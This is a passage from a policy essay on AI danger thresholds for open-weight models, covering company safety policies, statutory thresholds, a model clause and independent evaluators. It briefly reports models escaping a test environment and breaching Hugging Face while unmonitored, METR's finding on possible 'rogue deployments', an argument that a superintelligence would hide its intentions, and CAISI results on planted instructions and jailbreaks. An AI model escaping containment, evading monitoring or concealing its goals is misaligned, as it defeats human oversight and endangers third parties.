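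Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that advocates will later campaign for a lower threshold. Tightening would be 55% likely with a campaign and 45% likely without one, because officials have other reasons to act. So p, the overall probability of tightening, is 50%, and the expected loss is $50 million. If the advocates could prove that they were sincere and would never campaign, p would fall only to 45% and the expected loss to $45 million. The company should refuse even though it believes them.

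| Case | p | L | p × L | Decision when B is $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates might campaign later | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | Refuse |
| Advocates certainly won't campaign | 45% | $100 million | $45 million | Refuse |
| A commitment restrains the officials | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | Accept |
| Officials will spare existing models | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | Accept |

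A commitment that made tightening slow, costly or open to challenge in court might reduce p to 20%, and the company should then accept even if it doesn't trust the advocates at all. The last row changes L instead of p, because the company would have less to lose from a later change if it believed that officials would spare the models it had already published.

These numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate p to within 20 percentage points. A startup that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million should also demand a much lower p than the formula implies. The formula's more serious flaw is that it treats refusing as safe, although officials can restrict open models either way.

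### What companies did with their own promises

The closest thing to a test of voluntary promises comes from the AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the idea behind many of their safety policies in its *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. In a second paper, Karnofsky (2024) added that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. This approach lets a company prepare for dangers that don't exist yet without slowing down in the meantime.

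An if-then commitment resembles conditional openness, but it specifies only what happens when a model has capability X. It omits the promise that matters most to open-source developers, that nobody will restrict a model without X. A company or government could therefore keep every if-then commitment it had made and still restrict harmless open models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted policies of this type in 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework respectively, and have revised them several times. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes (Anthropic, 2026).

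| Date | Company | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, and split the one for automating AI research | Mostly tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced its ban on releasing models above "medium risk" with a duty to have adequate safeguards | Mostly looser |
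| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security had to stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped its promise to hold models back until risks were acceptable, and added public risk reports and safety roadmaps | Looser on restraint, tighter on disclosure |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold and its freedom to pause | Little change |
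| Late April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI | Required more monitoring, security and safety documentation during training | Tighter |

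The February 2026 change, Version 3.0, went furthest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 turned the demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and committed Anthropic itself mainly to reports and goals. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure. Amodei made his offer on open models five months after the February change.

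There is a good argument for the rewrite. If crossing a threshold would oblige a company to stop work, everyone involved has a motive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

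OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as permission to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. An open-weight release could trigger the clause, because users can remove its safeguards. This would loosen OpenAI's rules without tightening the open developer's.

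OpenAI has since kept a promise that slowed its own work. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model with "critical" capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had critical hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. By late September, the company wanted structured safety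 documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continued, as OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains.

OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time because its models had escaped their test environment during an internal hacking test that summer and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A written promise also depends on the people who apply it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

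None of these revisions dealt with open weights. The companies were changing limits on their own conduct, so their record is not evidence of whether safety advocates will tighten a threshold for open developers. It does show that a published promise offers weak protection when its maker can rewrite it alone. The direction of the change probably depends on what makes the promise hard to keep. A company that has promised to pause would lose revenue by pausing, so it will be tempted to loosen its limits. An advocate who has promised to tolerate open models will be tempted to tighten the threshold if they come to fear a model it allows.

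OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, also recommends that governments adopt safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. It calls for duties on companies that host and run models, which would include those serving open ones. Yet OpenAI also signed the July letter in support of open weights.

### If a first disaster brings a ban anyway

In August 2026, Scott Alexander advised safety advocates in Astral Codex Ten not to spend effort on banning open-weight models. He thinks the public resents even the smallest burden of preparing for a danger, then overreacts once it arrives, so he advises pushing for early action only where acting after the first warning would be too late.

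He puts a superintelligent AI taking over humanity in that category, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. He doesn't include criminals who use open models, because he expects hackers to cause billions of dollars in damage and governments to then panic and ban the models. Bioterrorism worries him more, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to bring a ban. He recognises that the main weakness in this argument is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be none between those two points.

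He thinks fighting supporters of open weights now would use up all the safety movement's political capital and still fail. He would rather state his prediction honestly, take no action, and give defenders of open models a chance to prove him wrong. He would still support otherwise good policies that happen to hurt open models, as long as advocates admitted the damage.

An advocate who takes this advice can sincerely promise not to campaign for a ban, but they hadn't planned to campaign for one anyway. The promise also doesn't cover the situation developers should fear most, because after an attack the government would act without waiting for safety groups to ask. And advocates can keep the promise while following Alexander in supporting policies that incidentally harm open models.

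If Alexander is right, the calculation also changes for the company that expected to gain $30 million. Suppose that 40 points of its 50% chance of tightening come from a disaster that would bring a ban whatever anyone had agreed, and 10 from everything else. A promise about ordinary tightening is then worth less than it appears, because it could not bring p below 40%, and by the simple formula the company should refuse. But the disaster would hurt the company just as much if it had refused. Accepting adds only the other 10 points of risk, an expected loss of $10 million, so the company should accept.

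His prediction may be wrong. He cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a warning that changes politics, but the tightening that followed mainly affected the company responsible, and the White House framework of early August exempted open models. Still, this is weak evidence about what would happen after a death, especially one involving an open model.

Concern for their reputation can still deter advocates from reversing their position. Schelling observed that people often keep agreements because they want to make others later, and that a large promise becomes more credible when the parties divide it into small steps and can stop if one side cheats. Safety advocates will need the cooperation of the same legislators, and sometimes the same open-source developers, for years. If an advocate who accepted models below a stated threshold in 2026 demanded a ban on them in 2028, opponents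 would quote the old statement in later negotiations. This deterrent works only if the threshold is specific and public. It also works better on a chief executive such as Amodei, who has made an offer publicly, than on an official who may leave office within a year or two.

Laws can make commitments harder to change. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework that ties parts of its safety practice to the California law and to the EU's code of practice, so it can no longer change those parts freely. Laws that restrain officials would work similarly. They could not stop a determined majority, but requiring hearings, published evidence or a new vote would create a delay during which a panic might subside.

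Reputation and law would probably do most to reduce the 10 points of ordinary tightening, which comes from lobbying or convenience. After a mass killing, few politicians would worry about breaking an agreement with software developers. Officials might still use the regime's tests to spare harmless models, but they might also use its staff to impose a ban more easily. In the example, if the regime raised the chance of a ban after a disaster from 40% to more than 60%, the company would do better to refuse.

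## Statutory wording that limits who can move a threshold

Developers who can't rely on a promise can still check the wording of the law. Legal texts that set AI thresholds differ in who may raise or lower the threshold and what findings they must make first. They also differ in who can review the change and what officials cannot change at all.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, and the European Commission can require them to withdraw a model from the market.

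The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that amends details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, the Commission must do so when needed to "reflect the state of the art". The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, which could justify raising or lowering the threshold.

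The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains more clearly that the purpose of updates is to keep the threshold singling out the most advanced models, which implies raising it while the largest training runs keep growing. But that document is only an explanation, and a later Commission could read the article differently.

Under the rules in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation*, the Commission has to consult experts from every member state on a delegated act and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Either body can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but earlier acts stay in force. If the Commission had already cut the threshold to 10^24, revoking its power would leave that threshold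 in place until the EU passed a new law.

The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as equivalent to one above it, based on factors such as the model's size, training data and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, but the burden of showing this is on the developer.

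The Commission's guidelines contain further thresholds that the Act does not protect. They treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto changes to the guidelines, though the EU's courts have the last word on what the Act means.

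So far, governments have pressed for a higher threshold. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still the same in July, and leaving it unchanged has tightened the rule, because more ordinary models pass it every year.

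### California's number and its copies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) writes both of its thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue, into the statute, so only the Legislature can change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to hear from the open-source community, among others, and favour definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify.

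The department is instructed to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier" and at well-resourced companies, which would normally mean raising the thresholds. But in the law's opening findings, the legislature also wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. A legislator who wanted to cover small open-source developers in 2030 could quote that finding as evidence that the change was principled.

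Some definitions matter as much as the numbers. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. That should protect a startup that fine-tunes a huge published model. The compute total also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so more models will pass 10^26 as developers use more compute for those stages.

SB 53 also contains a limited version of marginal risk. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't defend a release by pointing out that a rival's open model already gives the same help.

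SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. A lower threshold would therefore mean paperwork and some legal exposure for an open-source developer, a much smaller burden than it would be under a law that let officials block releases.

New York first passed a threshold that combined 10^26 FLOP with $100 million in compute costs, then replaced it with California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats some of California's findings almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to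 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An agency normally can't change a number in a statute through its rules, but it can interpret a vague phrase more broadly.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also uses a 10^26 threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Senate's text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* copies California's definition of deployment, which includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

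This arrangement gives open-source developers some protection, because three legislatures would have to vote separately to lower the threshold everywhere. But a federal change could spread quickly, because SB 53 directs the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would be under pressure to follow.

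### Two federal rules that did not last

President Biden's October 2023 executive order left it to the commerce secretary to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the default threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The secretary could raise or lower these numbers without making any particular finding. The order gave no power to block a release. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order.

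Open-source advocates might want to copy the order's separate biological threshold. A low threshold for one hazard lets officials monitor a small specialised model without lowering the threshold for every chatbot.

The export rule of January 2025 was much more lenient towards open models. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that some analysts called this exemption a loophole. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, even those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

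This exemption depended on the Commerce Department's judgement that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The department could have reversed that judgement without the usual public comments and court review, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires both. Instead, in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule.

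| Text | Who can change the number | Direction | Finding required | Check on a change | Excluded outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Commission | Either | The change is needed to reflect the state of the art | Veto by Parliament or Council; EU courts | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice | Either | None | Governor's veto | Risks from information available outside AI models |
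| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Legislature | Either | None | Governor's veto | Largely follow California |
| Biden's 2023 order | Commerce secretary or president | Either | None | Weak; the order created no enforceable rights | Nothing |
| January 2025 export rule | Commerce Department | Either, but rose with the best open model | None for a new rule | Weak; exempt from most procedural law | Published weights |

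### Where the drafting devices fail

Writing a number into a statute stops an official from changing it alone, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. The effective rule still changes over time, as it has in the EU. Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed revenue threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation, but California's law does not. If prices rose 3% a year, California's $500 million threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years.

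When a law combines a compute test with a money test, its reach depends on whether both tests must be met or only one. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that meet both. If the Legislature lowered the compute number, a newly covered company with little revenue would face only the lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model, reporting serious incidents and respecting whistleblower rules. Illinois bill SB 3444 covers a model that either used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute, so lowering either number would add models. Developers might not mind, because the bill would also shield a covered developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and met some other conditions. An open-source startup just below the threshold would get no such shield.

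Indexing lets a threshold move without anyone deciding to move it. The 2025 export rule used the best open model as its index, which worked because the rule did not restrict open models. The same index would fail in a law that limits open release, because domestic developers could not publish anything stronger than the threshold. Only foreign releases could raise it, and a government worried about Chinese models might refuse to count them. An index based on the best closed model would avoid this problem, but it would let the permitted level of danger rise as closed companies advanced.

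A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset and expired in 2004 when Congress did not act. But Congress renewed the surveillance power in section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act several times before it lapsed in 2020, so a sunset may only delay a law becoming permanent. The EU's delegation to the Commission has the opposite default, since its five-year term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A sunset can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because if one law both restricts models above a threshold and guarantees freedom below it, the guarantee expires with the restriction.

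"Nothing in this act shall be construed" clauses limit how courts and officials may read a law. They seldom limit what officials do under other laws, which is the weakness of the disclaimer in Trump's June 2026 order. SB 53, by contrast, contains a clause requiring it to be read liberally to achieve its purposes, which could lead a court to side with the state in a doubtful case.

An outright exclusion is stronger because it removes a subject from officials' power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets presidents restrict foreign trade in an emergency, but forbids them to regulate the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exclusion to stop the Commerce Department from banning TikTok. Congress passed a new law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. An exclusion can therefore stop a president who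 relies on the existing statute, but Congress can still get around it by passing a new law.

State "right to compute" laws try to limit regulation of computing in general. Montana's 2025 law allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Other states have considered similar bills. These laws don't bind the federal government, and the legislatures that pass them can repeal them. A court might also find that preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, or that publishing weights isn't a use of computing resources.

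### How much discretion to allow

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law called for "adaptive institutions" that update their standards over time. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this gives such institutions discretion, and that a body that rewrites its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it, usually a large AI company. Khan thinks adaptability is the right goal but wants changes to the standards to follow the process in the Administrative Procedure Act, because public comment would make capture harder and advance notice would let industry plan.

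Khan also points out that audit and testing duties make it more expensive for a startup to enter the frontier tier, and the blueprint doesn't define where that tier begins. Open-source developers therefore have reason to want the threshold written into the statute, which would tell them when the duties begin and stop an agency from changing the threshold at a rival's request.

Courts may now check agencies more closely, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, without deferring to the agency. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. A law covering models that are "dangerous, as determined by the agency" would leave developers much less to argue about in court than a law that defines the term itself.

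The "Safeguards against overreach" section of Anthropic's framework lists options that lawmakers could combine to limit the agency's discretion. The first would make the agency sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. In an emergency the agency could act before the court ruled, but its order would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. The second would let the agency respond only to listed violations, not to its own view of the risk. Three of these violations concern missing reports or an inadequate outside evaluation, and the fourth is a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

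The third option would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let developers go to court quickly. Open developers would still do worse even if treated identically, because safeguards count in a model's favor in the finding of risk, and users can remove them from an open model.

These options restrain what the agency may do to a particular company. They do little about the 10^25 number, which Anthropic covers in a separate provision for yearly review. That provision suggests a possible broader role for agency rulemaking, but does not state whether the agency could change the number or only recommend changing it. The framework therefore gives more detail about how an agency would punish a developer than about who decides which developers it can regulate.

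The US Constitution might provide stronger limits, if publishing weights counts as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove the case, and can hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. Applied to weights, this would require the agency to go to court to block a release, whereas a licence applicant usually has to wait for the agency's approval.

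Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues, by contrast, that a ban on transmitting dangerous weights targets what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code, which is far more expressive than weights. If that is right, open-source developers can't count on judges to impose the *Freedman* protections, and Congress would have to write them into the statute. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more optimistic for open developers, finding that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

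### What Congress is drafting

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court.

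The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. The bill might not cover open models while they trail the leaders, but the negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not check who would define "most advanced". The negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

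The bill would also override state AI laws. A single national rule would spare open-source developers from following every state's threshold, but it would put all the power to tighten the threshold in one place. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals, and even then only for the matters Congress regulates. An open developer who accepted Anthropic's federal threshold could still face a lower one in some states.

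In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in early June as a discussion draft, a version circulated for comment before formal introduction. Its sponsors can still change any number in it. Neither effort had become law by early December.

### A model clause

A drafter could combine the stronger devices in a clause like this one, for a law that lets a federal agency block dangerous open models:

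1. No official may prohibit, delay or penalise the publication, hosting or use of a model's weights unless the model is covered or paragraph 6 applies.
2. A model is covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP and it does at least as well as the reference model named in this Act on the official test for a biological, chemical or cyber hazard.
3. The agency may lower the 10^26 figure only as far as the training compute of an existing model that matches the reference model on one of those tests. It must adopt a stronger reference model once better defences have made the present one harmless.
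4. Anyone may petition for a change in either direction. The agency must take public comments, publish its evidence and answer within 180 days. It may not rely on a developer's nationality, its prices or its use of another model's outputs.
5. Anyone affected may challenge a decision in federal court, which must rule within 60 days. The agency bears the burden of proof, and its decision has no effect until the court rules.
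6. If a model materially assists an attack that kills people, the agency may stop the publication and hosting of that model, and of any that match it on the relevant test, for 30 days. Only a court may extend the order.
7. If the agency has not decided whether a model is covered within 30 days of receiving it, the developer may publish.
8. A lower figure does not apply to weights already published.
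9. No earlier law authorises what paragraph 1 forbids. A later law does so only if it names this section.

Paragraph 7 borrows from OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. Paragraph 9 copies a rule from the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which applies to later federal laws unless they exclude it by name. The clause has no expiry date, because one would also end the guarantee in paragraph 1.

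Suppose the reference model took 10^26 FLOP, and a year later somebody matches it on the pathogen test with 3.3 × 10^25. A safety group petitions the same day, and the agency can lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 but no further. A developer who used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and filtered biology papers out of the training data would then have to submit its model for testing, but could publish it if it scored below the reference model on every test. Under a threshold based only on compute, that model would be covered whatever it could do.

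A new threshold could be out of date by the time it takes effect, because the agency may take 180 days and the court another 60. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the compute needed will have roughly halved by then, to about 1.6 × 10^25, and the new figure will be about twice as high as it should be. Paragraph 8 would protect anyone who published an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The drafter could let the agency lower the threshold in advance, using a forecast of efficiency, but the law would then cover models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Safety advocates and open-source advocates would disagree about which mistake is worse, but they could bargain over the length of the 180-day period.

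Suppose an attacker uses an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. For 30 days, the agency can stop American sites from hosting that model and any other that matches it on the pathogen test, but it can't recall copies that people already have. If the attacker's model matches the reference model, the agency has the evidence it needs to lower the threshold fivefold, and open-source advocates would have little reason to complain.

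The clause works badly if the attacker's model scores below the reference model. Congress would then have set the reference too high, and the agency can only raise it. The agency could halt releases for 30 days, but after that it would need a court to extend the order or Congress to change the law. Congress can act fast after an attack, as it did when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of 11 September 2001. Paragraph 9 would not stop a hurried ban, because its drafters would only have to name the section. The emergency power might still help open-source developers, because a frightened Congress has less reason to ban every open model if it can see officials acting.

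The third case is a president who wants to suppress open models for reasons unrelated to danger, perhaps to help closed companies or to punish China. Officials could not cite nationality or distillation as grounds for blocking a model, and paragraph 9 would stop them from using existing export-control law instead. They could not stall a release by ignoring the developer's file, because the developer could publish after 30 days.

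The officials could still tamper with the test. If they made the pathogen test so easy that the reference model and a harmless chatbot both scored 99%, the chatbot would match the reference model and be covered. The published evidence would let a developer expose this in court, where the agency would have to prove its case. That protection would depend on how well the judge understood the testing, and the officials could keep some questions secret on security grounds.

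The clause would offer the least protection against informal pressure. An official could call a cloud company that wants government contracts and suggest that it stop hosting a model. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A developer could rely on that ruling only if a court accepted that publishing weights is speech and someone at the cloud company was willing to testify about the call.

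## Independent assessors and whether open-source advocates trust them

The model clause is weakest where the officials who want a restriction also run the test. If an independent assessor ran it instead, a regulator, safety group or rival company could still argue that an open model was too dangerous to publish, but the assessor would measure whether it had crossed the threshold.

### What an assessor can settle

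An independent assessor would mainly stop officials from tightening a threshold by reinterpreting it. If a law names a test and an outside body runs it, an official can't decide after a month of cyberattacks that a weak model now counts as dangerous. An assessor helps much less when a legislature lowers the threshold, because an honest assessor will then report that more models are above it. It doesn't help when officials restrict a model for another reason, such as the developer's nationality.

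Without an independent assessor, developers usually judge their own models. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss for more safety tests, trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own internal standard without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. METR advised OpenAI on the gpt-oss experiments and published its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October, but OpenAI still made the decision. Safety advocates distrust this arrangement because the developer has an interest in the result, and open-source advocates distrust regulators for the same reason.

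### Who the assessors are

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It is independent of safety groups and AI companies, but it is in the same department as the officials who put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a government body, but not a regulator.

METR relies mostly on donations, and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had never accepted payment from those companies for running evaluations. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment"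 that would run without any human's knowledge. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

Private firms also test models. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the security companies Graphistry, Semgrep and XBOW assessed its hacking skills, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who is in charge | Access | What it publishes |
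|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Commerce Department | Downloads open models; reaches closed ones through cloud services, some with safeguards switched off | Scores and methods, but not every test |
| AISI | UK taxpayers | UK government | Tests both open and closed models | Results, costs and limitations |
| METR | Donors, including AISI | Its own board | Internal models and staff at leading companies | Reports, with companies' consent for non-public evidence |
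| Epoch AI | Donors, including the foundation Coefficient Giving | Its own board | Mostly released models | An index of model ability |
| Security firms | Their customers | Their owners | Mostly released models | Selected results |

Only the government bodies and METR have much access to unreleased closed models. An assessor who wants to test an open model before release also needs the developer's cooperation.

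### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models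 also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The government had chosen the subject before testing began, because President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

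Eric Hartford, who publishes open models that don't refuse requests, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, tested no other open models, never looked for American bias in American models, and used secret benchmarks that nobody could reproduce.

Some of Hartford's criticism is wrong or beside the point. NIST's announcement did not allege backdoors, and gpt-oss is an open model. Most of the capability tests were public, including the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the science benchmark GPQA, according to *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* in Tom's Hardware. CAISI built its own test for Chinese censorship because no standard one existed. But Hartford's criticism of the politics is well founded. Whether a model repeats Communist Party talking points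 has no bearing on whether it can help someone make a pathogen, and Lutnick used CAISI's measurements to argue against a whole country's models.

Nathan Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand made a narrower complaint in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025). They found that CAISI's scores on three knowledge benchmarks matched DeepSeek's own within the usual error, but that its scores on SWE-bench Verified were far too low because CAISI had used a weak harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files.

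If a danger threshold had been in force, this mistake would have helped DeepSeek. High scores attract customers, but a developer that wants to publish a powerful model may prefer a low score that keeps it below the threshold. If CAISI adopted the stronger harnesses that open-source developers ask for, it would rate their models more accurately, and some of them would cross the threshold sooner.

### The second round, on DeepSeek V4

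CAISI addressed some of the criticism in its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which the model did well. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommended, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to rule out errors, and acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tended to be lower than other evaluators'.

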